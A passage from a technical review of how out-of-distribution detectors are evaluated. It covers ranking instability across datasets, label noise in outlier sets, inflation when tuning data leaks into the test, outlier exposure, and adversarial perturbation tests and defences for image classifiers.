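The study tested 21 detectors on eight outlier datasets in four categories: near outliers, far outliers, "extreme" outliers such as handwritten digits, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures. The category of outlier explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. A category that is equally hard for every detector also adds to this variance, so the figure does not show that the ranking of detectors changed. The interaction between detector and classifier explained another 21%, or 33% when the near outliers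 were excluded. The best choice of detector therefore depends considerably on how the classifier was trained.

SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations before computing a score, had the best average rank, but it was only 5.2 out of 21. SCALE and similar methods were the best or close to the best on the standard version of ResNet-50. Researchers often develop detectors on this version, and newer training methods change the activation patterns that these detectors use. GRAM, which uses correlations between activations at several layers, was more consistent.

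Average detection AUROC tended to rise with classifier accuracy up to the accuracy of the standard classifier, then fell slightly as accuracy rose further.

The classifier's mistakes can also distort the comparison between detectors. Classifier confidence had an AUROC of 0.907 when the classifier had labelled the in-distribution images correctly, but only 0.677 when it had labelled them wrongly. GRAM's AUROC was about 0.897 in both cases. Confidence separates mislabelled images from outliers poorly, so its AUROC depends on how many in-distribution images the classifier mislabels.

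### Rankings change with the in-distribution data

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* tests whether a detector that does well on ImageNet also does well with other in-distribution data. It covers seven zero-shot detectors, 17 in-distribution datasets and three models trained on captioned images. A zero-shot detector needs no training on the in-distribution images. It computes how similar an image is to the name of each known class, and most such detectors flag images that match none of the names well.

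The table shows the percentage of outliers that some of these detectors accept at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so lower is better. It includes a Mahalanobis detector, which does use unlabelled in-distribution images.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 41.5 | 30.2 | 81.1 | 56.7 |
| MCM | 60.0 | 19.4 | 82.4 | 30.8 |
| MaxLogit | 72.7 | 14.5 | 61.5 | 23.5 |
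| Mahalanobis | 96.6 | 18.1 | 37.7 | 0.2 |

The four detectors' order on handwritten digits is the reverse of their ImageNet order, so someone who chose CSP for a digit reader because of its ImageNet results would have picked the worst of the four.

Each column uses OpenOOD's outliers for that in-distribution dataset, so both the in-distribution images and the outliers change between columns. In other tests, the researchers used the same set of outliers with different in-distribution datasets, and the best detector still changed. The study is therefore evidence about moving a detector to a new task, and only indirectly about how it handles new outliers in the same task.

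The paper explains the reversals by separating two quantities. The "level" is an image's highest similarity to any class name, and the "sharpness" is that similarity minus the average. For example, an image with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three class names has a higher level than one with 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15, but both have a sharpness of about 0.067.

MaxLogit uses only the level. MCM turns the similarities into probabilities that sum to one. This removes any shift shared by all the similarities, so MCM gives the two images the same score. With a collection of bird species as the in-distribution data, the level separates familiar images from outliers almost perfectly, and MaxLogit accepts 2% of outliers while MCM accepts 23%. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, sharpness is more informative than the level.

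Other detectors add outside knowledge. NegLabel, for example, also compares each image with words from a large dictionary that do not describe the known classes. Compared with MCM, this lowered the share of accepted outliers by 13.1 percentage points on ImageNet, but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on handwritten digits. NegLabel selected nearly the same words for each dataset, and they were much less useful for digits.

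Each detector accepted more than 80% of outliers for at least one of the 17 in-distribution datasets. To reduce these failures, the paper proposes converting the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles of the in-distribution data, then judging the image by whichever percentile most strongly suggests an outlier. Over five of the tasks, this lowered the average share of outliers that MCM accepted from 42.6% to 30.5%. It also makes the initial choice of detector less important.

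### Outlier datasets that mislead

A detector can get a poor result because the outlier dataset contains images that are not outliers. Krumpl and colleagues describe two ways this has happened with ImageNet. Some outlier classes overlap with training classes, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In other outlier classes, some images happen to show objects from training classes, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky.

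Suppose that 10% of the images in an outlier dataset are mislabelled and are actually in-distribution. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a perfect detector catches all the real outliers and, if it treats the mislabelled images like any other in-distribution images, flags 5% of them. Its measured detection rate is therefore 90.5%. A worse detector that responds only to the dataset's style of photography might flag 92% of the real outliers and 92% of the mislabelled images. It would rank higher despite missing 8% of the real outliers.

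The other convention, which reports the false-positive rate at a detection rate of 95%, exaggerates the problem. To reach that detection rate, a perfect detector must flag half of the mislabelled images. Because these resemble the in-distribution images, it must also flag about half of the in-distribution images, which gives a false-positive rate of about 50%.

NINCO, a response to this problem, contains 5,879 images from 64 classes, chosen so that none of them shows an ImageNet class. It has only about 92 images per class on average, which limits what it can establish about any one class. A detector that catches all 92 images of a class could still miss about 3% of all images of that class.

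Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* confirms that an image in Places, a popular source of outliers, is a duplicate of one in ImageNet. No detector can sensibly accept one copy and flag the other. The paper also found that a similarity threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in traditional outlier datasets. It acknowledges that these figures don't estimate how many images are mislabelled, because a weak similarity score would also accept many real outliers.

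Pre-training can inflate a detector's test results. ImageNet-OOD is larger than NINCO, with 31,807 images from 637 classes, but its images come from the larger version of ImageNet that developers often use to pre-train networks. Krumpl and colleagues warn that such a network may already have been trained on similar images. The same concern applies to SSB-hard, whose classes come from the same collection. A deployed detector can reasonably use a pre-trained network, but a good result on classes from the pre-training data does not show that the detector can detect classes absent from its training.

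#### A collection with cleaner labels

Krumpl and colleagues collected ICONIC-444 in a way that avoids several of these problems. They dropped food and other small objects past a camera, one class at a time, and cleaned the machine after each run. Each of the 3.1 million images shows a different object, and the 444 classes do not overlap. In one task, a classifier learns to tell 12 kinds of wheat apart. The other foods serve as near outliers, materials such as glass and stones as far outliers, and photographs from four public datasets as extreme outliers.

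Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors on four such tasks. GRAM was the best, with these average shares of accepted outliers:

| False-alarm rate | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 54.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector based on classifier confidence accepted 57% of the extreme outliers. This is a very poor result, since classifiers of nuts or grain often gave high confidence to photographs of landscapes and animals.

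SCALE ranked 14th by its average result at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though the same three researchers had found in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that it had the best average rank on ImageNet. They suggest that images of single objects on a plain background produce more regular features, which favours detectors that measure those features directly.

Even a category average can hide serious failures. For a classifier of almond products, GRAM accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, though a person would easily tell either from an almond.

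### Evidence from materials, control and language

Most detectors come from research on image classification, so their success may depend on features that a classifier has learned to group by class. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 post-hoc detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness. They divided the materials by composition or crystal structure and treated the larger group as in-distribution. For example, a network might learn from non-oxides and then receive oxides as outliers.

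The best detector had a mean AUROC of only 0.531 across 264 combinations of property, network and division. It measured the angle between a material's features and those of its nearest training example. Every detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate the two groups using the networks' features. These classifiers had seen labelled outliers, so their results indicate how much information the features contain. For refractive index and shear modulus, the classifiers averaged an AUROC of about 0.60 and the detectors about 0.52, so the features contained some information that the detectors did not use. For the other three properties, even the classifiers performed at chance, so a better score computed from the same features would probably not help.

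Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict some properties from coarse quantities such as density, without keeping details of composition. This is plausible for bulk modulus, but less so for the formation energy of perovskites, which depends strongly on the elements they contain.

Not all of these poor results are dangerous failures. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network was at least as accurate on the outliers as on familiar materials. In those cases, a builder who wants to flag only unreliable predictions would not need a detector to separate the two groups. In the other 153, detection improved as the network's errors on outliers grew relative to its errors on familiar materials. But measuring errors on outliers before deployment requires labelled outliers.

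#### Faults in a control system

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a program that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine, partway through each flight and counted the faulty moments as the positive class.

No detector was best for every fault. A detector that summarises recent sensor readings had an AUROC of 0.999 for sensor noise. The hardest fault to detect altered the spacecraft's motion only when the main engine fired. The best detector for that fault predicts the next state from the current state and action. It had an AUROC of 0.636 for the fault and the highest average AUROC of any detector, 0.874.

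Detection also depended on the strength of the fault. When Mittag and colleagues made every movement of the spacecraft too large, the same detector's AUROC rose from 0.608 at the weakest setting to 0.927 at the strongest. A benchmark that includes each fault at only one strength can therefore make a detector look good or bad at finding that fault, depending on the strength chosen.

Their experiment also shows that a detector can score well on a test for the wrong reason. One detector measured how quickly similar flights drift apart, and it had an average AUROC of 0.901 when they compared moments before and after a fault began. However, it also separated early from late moments in flights with no fault, with an AUROC of 0.812. When they compared faulty flights with normal ones at the same moments, its average fell to 0.539, because it had mostly learned how much time had passed.

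A high AUROC did not guarantee a timely alarm either. The detector with the best average AUROC took a mean of 272 time steps, out of a maximum of 334, to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score it had given to any normal moment in a validation set. All these results come from one game and one trained program, so they show that rankings can change, but not how detectors would rank on a real robot.

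#### Uncertainty in language models

An uncertainty probe is a small model that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Like an out-of-distribution detector, the probe needs to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on, though it doesn't have to identify them as outliers. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed earlier papers and found that 54% had tested only one type of shift, and that no two had used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets.

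Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes and varied how closely the training data resembled the test data. The table shows results for short answers from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 is the best possible ranking of answers by reliability, 0 is chance, and a negative score is worse than chance.

| Training data for the probe | SAPLMA | HUQ-SATMD | Uhead, two layers | Language model's own probability |
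|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

HUQ-SATMD does worse than chance in the third row, but it would seem robust if tested only on the second, where its score is no lower than on familiar data. Testing on familiar data alone would also not reveal the difference between SAPLMA and Uhead, which have equal scores there but very different ones under larger shifts.

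The language model's own probability for its answer needs no training data, so its score does not change with the training data. But it scored −0.01 on long answers, so it is not a general solution. The probes also performed close to chance on long answers outside their training data. This result depends partly on the grading method, since scores were somewhat higher when another language model graded the answers.

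### How many sources a test covers

A single bad result can prove that a detector is not robust. For example, a detector that misses most wood pellets is not robust over any class of out-distributions that includes a distribution of wood pellets, regardless of how they were chosen for the test. Collections with many types of outlier are valuable because testing on them reveals more of these failures.

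Good results are much weaker evidence. Suppose, unrealistically, that OpenOOD's six outlier datasets for CIFAR-10 were a random sample of all the sources a deployed classifier might encounter. If a detector did well on all six, the formula for the miss rate would apply to sources instead of images.

| Sources tested, all with good results | 95% upper limit on the share of sources with bad results |
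|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even these limits are too optimistic, because benchmark builders do not choose datasets at random, and datasets in the same collection may be similar. BROAD's four corruption datasets are all altered ImageNet photographs, so they are not four independent sources. The wheat task in ICONIC-444 has 375 classes of near outlier, but the same machine photographed all of them against the same blue background.

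This matters less for someone building a sorting machine. The operator controls the camera and the lighting, knows roughly which objects could end up on the conveyor, and can photograph many of them for a test. The builder of a general image classifier has no comparable list of what users might upload.

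## Tests on datasets withheld from tuning

Nobody can test a detector on every source of outliers, but a developer can tune it on some sources and check whether it also works on another. Standard tests often omit this check. If a developer tunes a detector on half of SVHN's house-number images, testing it on the other half will show whether it has memorised the tuning images, but a detector that has only learned to spot a large central digit will still pass.

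### OD-test

Shafaei and colleagues proposed OD-test to prevent this leak. It uses one dataset as the normal data, another to tune the detector and a third to test it. For example, a developer using CIFAR-10 as the normal data might tune the detector on pictures of clothing and test it on handwritten digits. The researchers ran each detector on all 308 compatible combinations of their datasets and compared the results with conventional tests on 46 pairs.

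An ordinary classifier trained to separate normal images from the tuning outliers was almost perfectly accurate on new images from the same two datasets. Its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. The tests gave equal weight to outliers and normal images, so if the classifier still accepted nearly all normal images, it caught only about 36% of the outliers. In general, conventional tests overestimated accuracy most for methods that had the most freedom to fit the tuning outliers.

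The detectors in this comparison date from 2018 or earlier, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest. ODIN, which slightly alters each image before measuring the classifier's confidence, did best on larger and more varied images, with an average accuracy below 80%.

OD-test also requires the threshold to transfer to new outliers. If normal images score below 0.3 and tuning outliers score above 0.9, a threshold of 0.6 separates them perfectly. Outliers from a third dataset that all score 0.5 would go undetected, even though the AUROC between them and normal images is 1. A good score can therefore have low accuracy because the threshold is in the wrong place.

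### Measuring the inflation

Lee and Kang measured the leak with AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. They split the in-distribution images and each outlier dataset into halves, and fitted each detector under two protocols:

- The within-dataset protocol fits the detector on one half of an outlier dataset and tests it on the other half.
- The hold-out protocol tests on the same images, but fits the detector on halves of all the other outlier datasets.

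They call the average difference in AUROC between the two the "inflation". The experiments covered 11 networks trained on ImageNet, with five outlier datasets, and six network architectures trained on CIFAR-100, with six outlier datasets.

For reference, they needed a good score with nothing to tune. They used whitened features, which are features rescaled so that familiar images vary equally in every direction, and computed each image's squared distance to the average of every class. Their score, VarRatio, is

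log(smallest distance) − log(variance of the distances).

An image with squared distances of 10, 50 and 60 to three classes is clearly closest to one of them and scores about −3.8. An image with squared distances of 40, 45 and 50 is not close to any of them and scores about 0.9, so it counts as less familiar.

The table compares VarRatio with increasingly flexible fitted detectors. The 13 summary scores include the distance to the nearest class and the classifier's margin between its top two labels.

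| Detector | ImageNet, dataset seen | ImageNet, dataset withheld | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| One constant | 0.8991 | 0.8939 | 0.8228 | 0.8075 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| Neural network on the same scores | 0.9337 | 0.8984 | 0.8762 | 0.7977 |
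| Linear fit on whitened features | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |
| Neural network on whitened features | 0.9908 | 0.9141 | 0.9421 | 0.7454 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on whitened features seems nearly perfect when it has seen the test dataset, with an AUROC 0.098 above VarRatio's. Withholding that dataset reduces the advantage to 0.025, so about three quarters of it came from having seen the dataset. On CIFAR-100, withholding the test dataset turns an apparent gain of 0.137 over VarRatio into a loss of 0.061, so a developer would do better to fit nothing.

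The difference is even clearer at a fixed threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same linear fit misses 5% of ImageNet's outliers when their dataset was used for fitting and 35% when it was withheld. For CIFAR-100, the miss rate rises from 26% to 80%.

One exception is that developers often choose a single constant on a dataset that the benchmark designates for validation. Lee and Kang did this for the constant α in the score "smallest distance − α · variance". The average AUROC was 0.8940 on ImageNet and 0.8074 on CIFAR-100, within 0.0002 of the results when they chose α on the other test datasets. They conclude that choosing one constant this way is sound.

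That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison could hardly have revealed much inflation, because the constant already came from a different source for every test dataset except the designated one. The result also concerns only one constant in one score. Mondal and colleagues tuned several other detectors on different outlier datasets and found that the choice of tuning dataset could change which detector did best.

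### What the detector learns about the dataset

The inflation depended more on whether the input showed which class an image was near than on the number of parameters. When Lee and Kang increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 while keeping the same 13 summary scores as input, the inflation rose by only 0.016. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters memorises its data, therefore does not explain the inflation.

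They tested this with the list of an image's distances to every class. Each position in the list belongs to a particular class, so sorting the distances from smallest to largest hides which class each one belongs to. Suppose house numbers usually fall closest to "truck". A detector fitted on the unsorted list can learn to flag images near "truck", which catches house numbers but misses X-rays that fall closest to "cat". Sorting the list prevents the detector from learning this rule.

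| Input to a linear fit | Inflation, ImageNet | Inflation, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| Unsorted distances | 0.083 | 0.168 |

The unsorted list produced more inflation on all 17 networks. In another control, Lee and Kang replaced the 13 summary scores, none of which identifies a class, with 13 random directions in the whitened features. The number of parameters stayed the same, but the inflation on ImageNet rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

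Hiding the class does not always improve a detector. With the test dataset withheld, the sorted list did better than the unsorted list on CIFAR-100 but slightly worse on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.901. The linear fit on whitened features had the best withheld result on ImageNet, despite its large inflation. High inflation means the within-dataset result is misleading, but the detector may still be the best one available.

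### Why a fit points towards the outliers it saw

The effect has a simple geometric explanation. A linear detector scores an image by how far its features lie in one direction, and fitting it on outliers turns that direction towards them. Let L be the distance from the centre of the in-distribution data to the centre of the test outliers, measured in units of the data's spread. If the fit has seen these outliers, it points straight at them and separates them by L. If it has seen only other outliers, whose centre lies at an angle θ to the test outliers, it separates the test outliers by L cos θ. The loss is therefore

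L − L cos θ = L(1 − cos θ).

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the in-distribution images form a round, bell-shaped cloud around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. House numbers form a similar cloud around (3, 0). The table shows how well a linear detector finds house numbers after fitting on three sources.

| Outliers used to fit the detector | Their centre | Separation of house numbers | AUROC on house numbers |
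|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| X-rays | (3, 4) | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Cartoons | (0, 4) | 0 | 0.50 |

The detector fitted on cartoons measures only height, and house numbers are no higher than familiar images. A score that measures distance from (0, 0) would have an AUROC of 0.95 on house numbers without fitting. It is slightly less accurate on the known outliers but does not depend on their direction.

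Lee and Kang converted AUROC to the same units of separation as the formula and compared its predictions with the measured inflation across 274 combinations of network and input on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.97. Different outlier datasets lay in nearly the same direction when the inputs hid the class, with an average cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.42 when the inputs revealed it. Adding feature directions mainly increased L, which explains why wide fits inflate more.

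The formula is exact only when the detector is linear and in-distribution images and outliers have the same spread. It lets a developer predict the inflation without running the hold-out protocol, but measuring θ requires some outliers from the test source, such as X-rays.

### How far outlier exposure carries

Outlier exposure raises the same problem, because it trains the whole classifier on example outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues kept their training and test outliers separate. Their house-number classifier successfully detected emojis as outliers, which shows that the benefit can carry over to outliers from a very different source.

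The variety of the training outliers affected detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10 classes of CIFAR-100, its average area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, was 78.5%. The average rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. When they used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

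Wang, Vaze and Han (journal version, 2025) found that the advantage of outlier exposure fades on larger problems. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised the average AUROC over six datasets from 0.944 to 0.986. For ImageNet, they tried both scene photographs and a collection of 15 million web photographs as training outliers.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Exposure to scenes | Exposure to web photographs |
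|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, easier | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| New classes, harder | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 0.679 | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Artistic pictures of ImageNet classes | 0.867 | 0.805 | 0.820 |

Scenes helped slightly with new classes, but both collections made the classifier worse at detecting altered images of known classes.

Wang, Vaze and Han attribute this to the distance between training and test outliers in the network's features. Detection worsened as this distance grew. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the images most similar to a test outlier were typically training outliers, but in the ImageNet experiments they often were not. This explanation fits the geometric account, but resemblance cannot fully explain the results. When they used the web photographs as training outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier instead, the average AUROC was still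 0.976, well above the 0.944 of ordinary training, even though these photographs overlapped less with the test outliers.

An average can also hide a failure to transfer. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure left the average AUROC almost unchanged (0.796, compared with 0.798 without it). But it raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.943 on house numbers and lowered it from 0.816 to 0.732 on resized scenes. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped with most new classes of object but not with handwritten digits.

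#### Training for the worst case

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, try to cover unseen sources by training on the outliers that the classifier handles worst. Their method, distributional-agnostic outlier exposure, aims to minimise the worst regret:

max over Q of [loss on Q − lowest achievable loss on Q].

The loss measures how far the classifier is from giving every class the same probability on outliers from Q. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss prevents training from concentrating on outliers that no classifier could handle well.

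Searching over every Q is impossible, so the method slightly changes the network's weights instead. For a layer with weights W and input x,

W(I + αA)x = W(x + αAx),

where I is the identity matrix, A describes the change and α sets its size. Changing the weights therefore has the same effect as changing the input. Doubling all the weights in the first layer, for instance, is equivalent to doubling every pixel value. At each training step, the method looks for a weight change that makes the regret on the example outliers large, then trains the network to do better under that change.

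Wang, Ye and colleagues compared this with ordinary outlier exposure on test datasets not used in training. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the average share of outliers that the detector accepted fell from 12.4% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10, from 45.7% to 25.4% for CIFAR-100 and from 73.8% to 59.8% for ImageNet.

Much of this improvement does not require a search for the worst case. On CIFAR-100, random weight changes alone lowered the share of accepted outliers to 32.5%, about two thirds of the full improvement. Adversarial training, which adds small perturbations to the images, lowered it only to 45.2%.

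The method is narrower than its name suggests. It replaces "every Q" with the variations that a limited weight change can produce from one collection of outliers, and by default it takes only one step towards the worst of them. These variations are not guaranteed to include anything like an X-ray.

### Tuning without outliers

Mondal and colleagues use some of the training classes as outliers instead of using outlier datasets. For CIFAR-10, they might leave out frogs and trucks, train a new network on the other eight classes, and tune the detector to flag frogs and trucks. They repeat this with other random choices of classes and look for the settings that work best on average. They then use the detector with these settings on the original network, which was trained on all ten classes.

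They compared tuning on left-out classes with tuning on images of random noise and on slightly perturbed training images. Tuning on left-out classes had the clearest advantage for detectors with several settings. VRA, for example, has three settings that control how it adjusts the network's activations. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution inputs, its AUROC was 0.747 after tuning on noise, 0.889 after tuning on perturbed images and 0.915 after tuning on left-out classes. The results were mixed for detectors with one setting.

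They also compared it with tuning on the outliers that OpenOOD supplies. On ImageNet, four of the five detectors did better on near outliers with the new method, but all five did worse on far outliers. PLF, a detector with seven settings, dropped the most, from 0.953 to 0.919. Left-out classes resemble the remaining ones, so tuning on them may not prepare a detector for outliers that look very different. The comparison also favours OpenOOD's tuning set, because that set comes from OpenImage-O, one of the far test datasets, so part of the difference may come from the leak that Lee and Kang measured.

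Lee and Kang tried the method on CIFAR-100 to choose their one constant. The result was worse than VarRatio, and the chosen value varied by a factor of about ten depending on which classes they left out. The method also takes a lot of compute because it requires training many networks. Mondal and colleagues used 50 class splits for CIFAR-10 alone.

### Sources that nobody withheld

Hold-out tests can use only datasets that someone has collected, so they still sample from sources that researchers thought of. Lee and Kang found that the inflation fell as they fitted detectors on more outlier datasets, and it was still falling when they had used all their datasets. But a trend over five or six datasets cannot show how a detector would do on a source unlike any of them.

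The withheld dataset may also closely resemble one that remains. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, withholding house numbers leaves handwritten digits among the datasets used for fitting, and withholding CIFAR-10 leaves Tiny ImageNet, another collection of object photographs. A stricter test withholds a whole group of similar datasets. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this for outlier exposure on data such as sensor readings. Its benchmark divides the outlier datasets into two groups, and the training outliers always come from the group not being tested.

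Researchers can also tune on withheld datasets without fitting anything to them. If a researcher tries ten detection scores and publishes the one that does best on the withheld datasets, those datasets have influenced the choice. The standard outlier datasets have also been public for years, so people who design detectors today know how earlier detectors performed on them.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the only known outliers are house numbers, centred on (3, 0), and X-rays, centred on (3, 4). A linear detector fitted on either source has an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the other, so it passes the hold-out test whichever source is withheld. On outliers centred on (−3, 0), its AUROC would be 0.10 or lower, because it would rate most of them as less likely to be outliers than the training data.

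## Searches for outliers that a detector misses

Instead of testing a detector on collected images, a tester can define a set A of permitted outliers, such as all slightly altered versions of one house number, and search it for the outlier that the detector finds most familiar. With s(x) as the detector score, the problem is

minimise s(x) over all x in A.

If the lowest score in A is above the threshold, the detector flags every image in A. If the search finds an image that scores below the threshold, the detector is not robust over any class of out-distributions that includes a source producing only that image. A good search finds rare misses that random sampling would probably not find. For example, a detector that misses one in a million images in A has a 99% chance of flagging all the images in a random sample of 10,000.

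### Small perturbations

Most such searches use a perturbation ball, in which each colour value may change by at most ε. A tester with access to the network can compute the gradient of the score, which gives the effect of each colour value on it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step

x ← x − α · sign(∇s(x)),

which moves every colour value by α in the direction that lowers the score. After each step, it returns any value that has left the ball to the ball's edge.

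Tiny changes to many values in an image can add up to a large change in a detector's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that reduces the score lowers it by 0.96. If each value instead moves up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.017. Adding random noise to test images therefore cannot replace a search.

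The tester can alter outliers so that the detector classifies them as in-distribution, or alter in-distribution images to cause false alarms. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a car that reads traffic signs. The detector may accept an altered mailbox, which the classifier then labels a stop sign. It may also reject an altered stop sign, so that the car does not respond to it.

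Altering both in-distribution images and outliers is a harder test than altering outliers alone. Suppose in-distribution images score 0.2, outliers score 0.6, and a perturbation can move any score by 0.25. Altered outliers score 0.35, which is still higher than 0.2. If the tester also raises the in-distribution scores to 0.45, the order reverses and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

### Training on altered images

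The usual defence is to search for harmful perturbations during training and teach the network to handle them. ACET, a method from 2019, does this for outliers. It alters example outliers to make the classifier as confident as possible, then penalises that confidence.

ALOE, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, alters both kinds of image. It minimises

worst classification loss near each training image + 0.5 · worst departure from equal class probabilities near each example outlier,

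averaged over the images. Chen and colleagues compared it with simpler kinds of training, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and six outlier datasets. They altered all the test images by at most 1/255, which is a single brightness level, in ten steps.

| Training | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.916 | 0.103 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 |
| Altered training images, no outliers | 0.872 | 0.667 |
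| Altered training images, unaltered outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 |

The ordinary classifier scores an altered outlier as more familiar than an altered in-distribution image about 90% of the time. Outlier exposure helps little, although it gives the best result on unaltered images. Most of the improvement comes from altering the training images, and also altering the example outliers adds a further 0.129.

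The results also depend on the classifier's task. With a traffic-sign classifier, outlier exposure alone kept an AUROC of 0.961 under the same search, but with CIFAR-100 even ALOE's AUROC fell from 0.837 to 0.612.

Later methods try to improve the example outliers. ATOM (2021) trains on the most informative ones instead of a random selection, and ATD (2022) uses an image generator to produce more of them.

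### Stable features

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) present AROS, a method that needs no outlier images. They first train a classifier on altered in-distribution images, then fit a bell-shaped distribution to its internal features for each class. They draw improbable points from these distributions to serve as outliers.

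The features z then pass through a layer that changes them over time according to dz/dt = h(z). A point z* is an equilibrium if h(z*) = 0, since features that start there do not move. It is stable if features that start close enough to it remain close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. In the simplest case, dz/dt = −(z − z*), the distance to z* shrinks by a factor of eᵗ after time t. AROS runs the layer for five units of time, which in this case would shrink a disturbance of 0.1 to 0.0007.

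The training objective pushes the features towards equilibria, and pushes the matrix of derivatives of h towards large negative entries on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere. Negative diagonal entries of large enough magnitude make the equilibrium asymptotically stable. A final layer separates the equilibria of in-distribution features from those of outliers.

The theory behind AROS applies only to features that start near an equilibrium, and a small change to an image can cause a large change in its features. Training discourages this but does not rule it out for any particular image, so the case for AROS depends on experiments. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, Mirzaei and Mathis altered all test images by up to 8/255, taking 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points.

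| Detector | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, altered | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.942 | 0.016 | 0.892 | 0.047 |
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.835 | 0.266 |
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.879 | 0.390 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.930 | 0.864 |

When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the stability terms with an ordinary classification loss, the AUROC on altered CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.801 to 0.176. It fell to 0.567 when they instead started from a classifier trained only on unaltered images.

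AROS's robustness came with lower scores on unaltered images. Over 15 pairs of datasets, it averaged 0.820 on these images, while DHM, a detector without such a defence, averaged 0.934. Under attack, AROS averaged 0.740 and DHM 0.016.

Mirzaei and Mathis also tested a detector that uses a generative model of the in-distribution images to try to remove perturbations before scoring. Its AUROC was only 0.610 on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 0.490 on altered ones. They explain that such a model tends to make outliers look more like its training images, which hides the differences the detector needs to find.

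### Flatter training and smoothed scores

Training on altered images can leave a network at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a slight change in its weights greatly increases the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) proposes SaGD, a training method that seeks flatter minima. At each step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. It also represents images on two kinds of curved surface. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, ten-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255 lowered SaGD's average AUROC over six outlier datasets from 0.958 to 0.947.

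ROSS requires no retraining. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to an input 25 times and score each noisy copy with an existing detector. They use a familiarity score, so higher values mean a more familiar input. The median m is hard to shift because a few extreme scores hardly affect it. They also measure the spread d, the median distance of the scores from m, which they expect to be larger for outliers. The final score is

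min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + 0.05/d),

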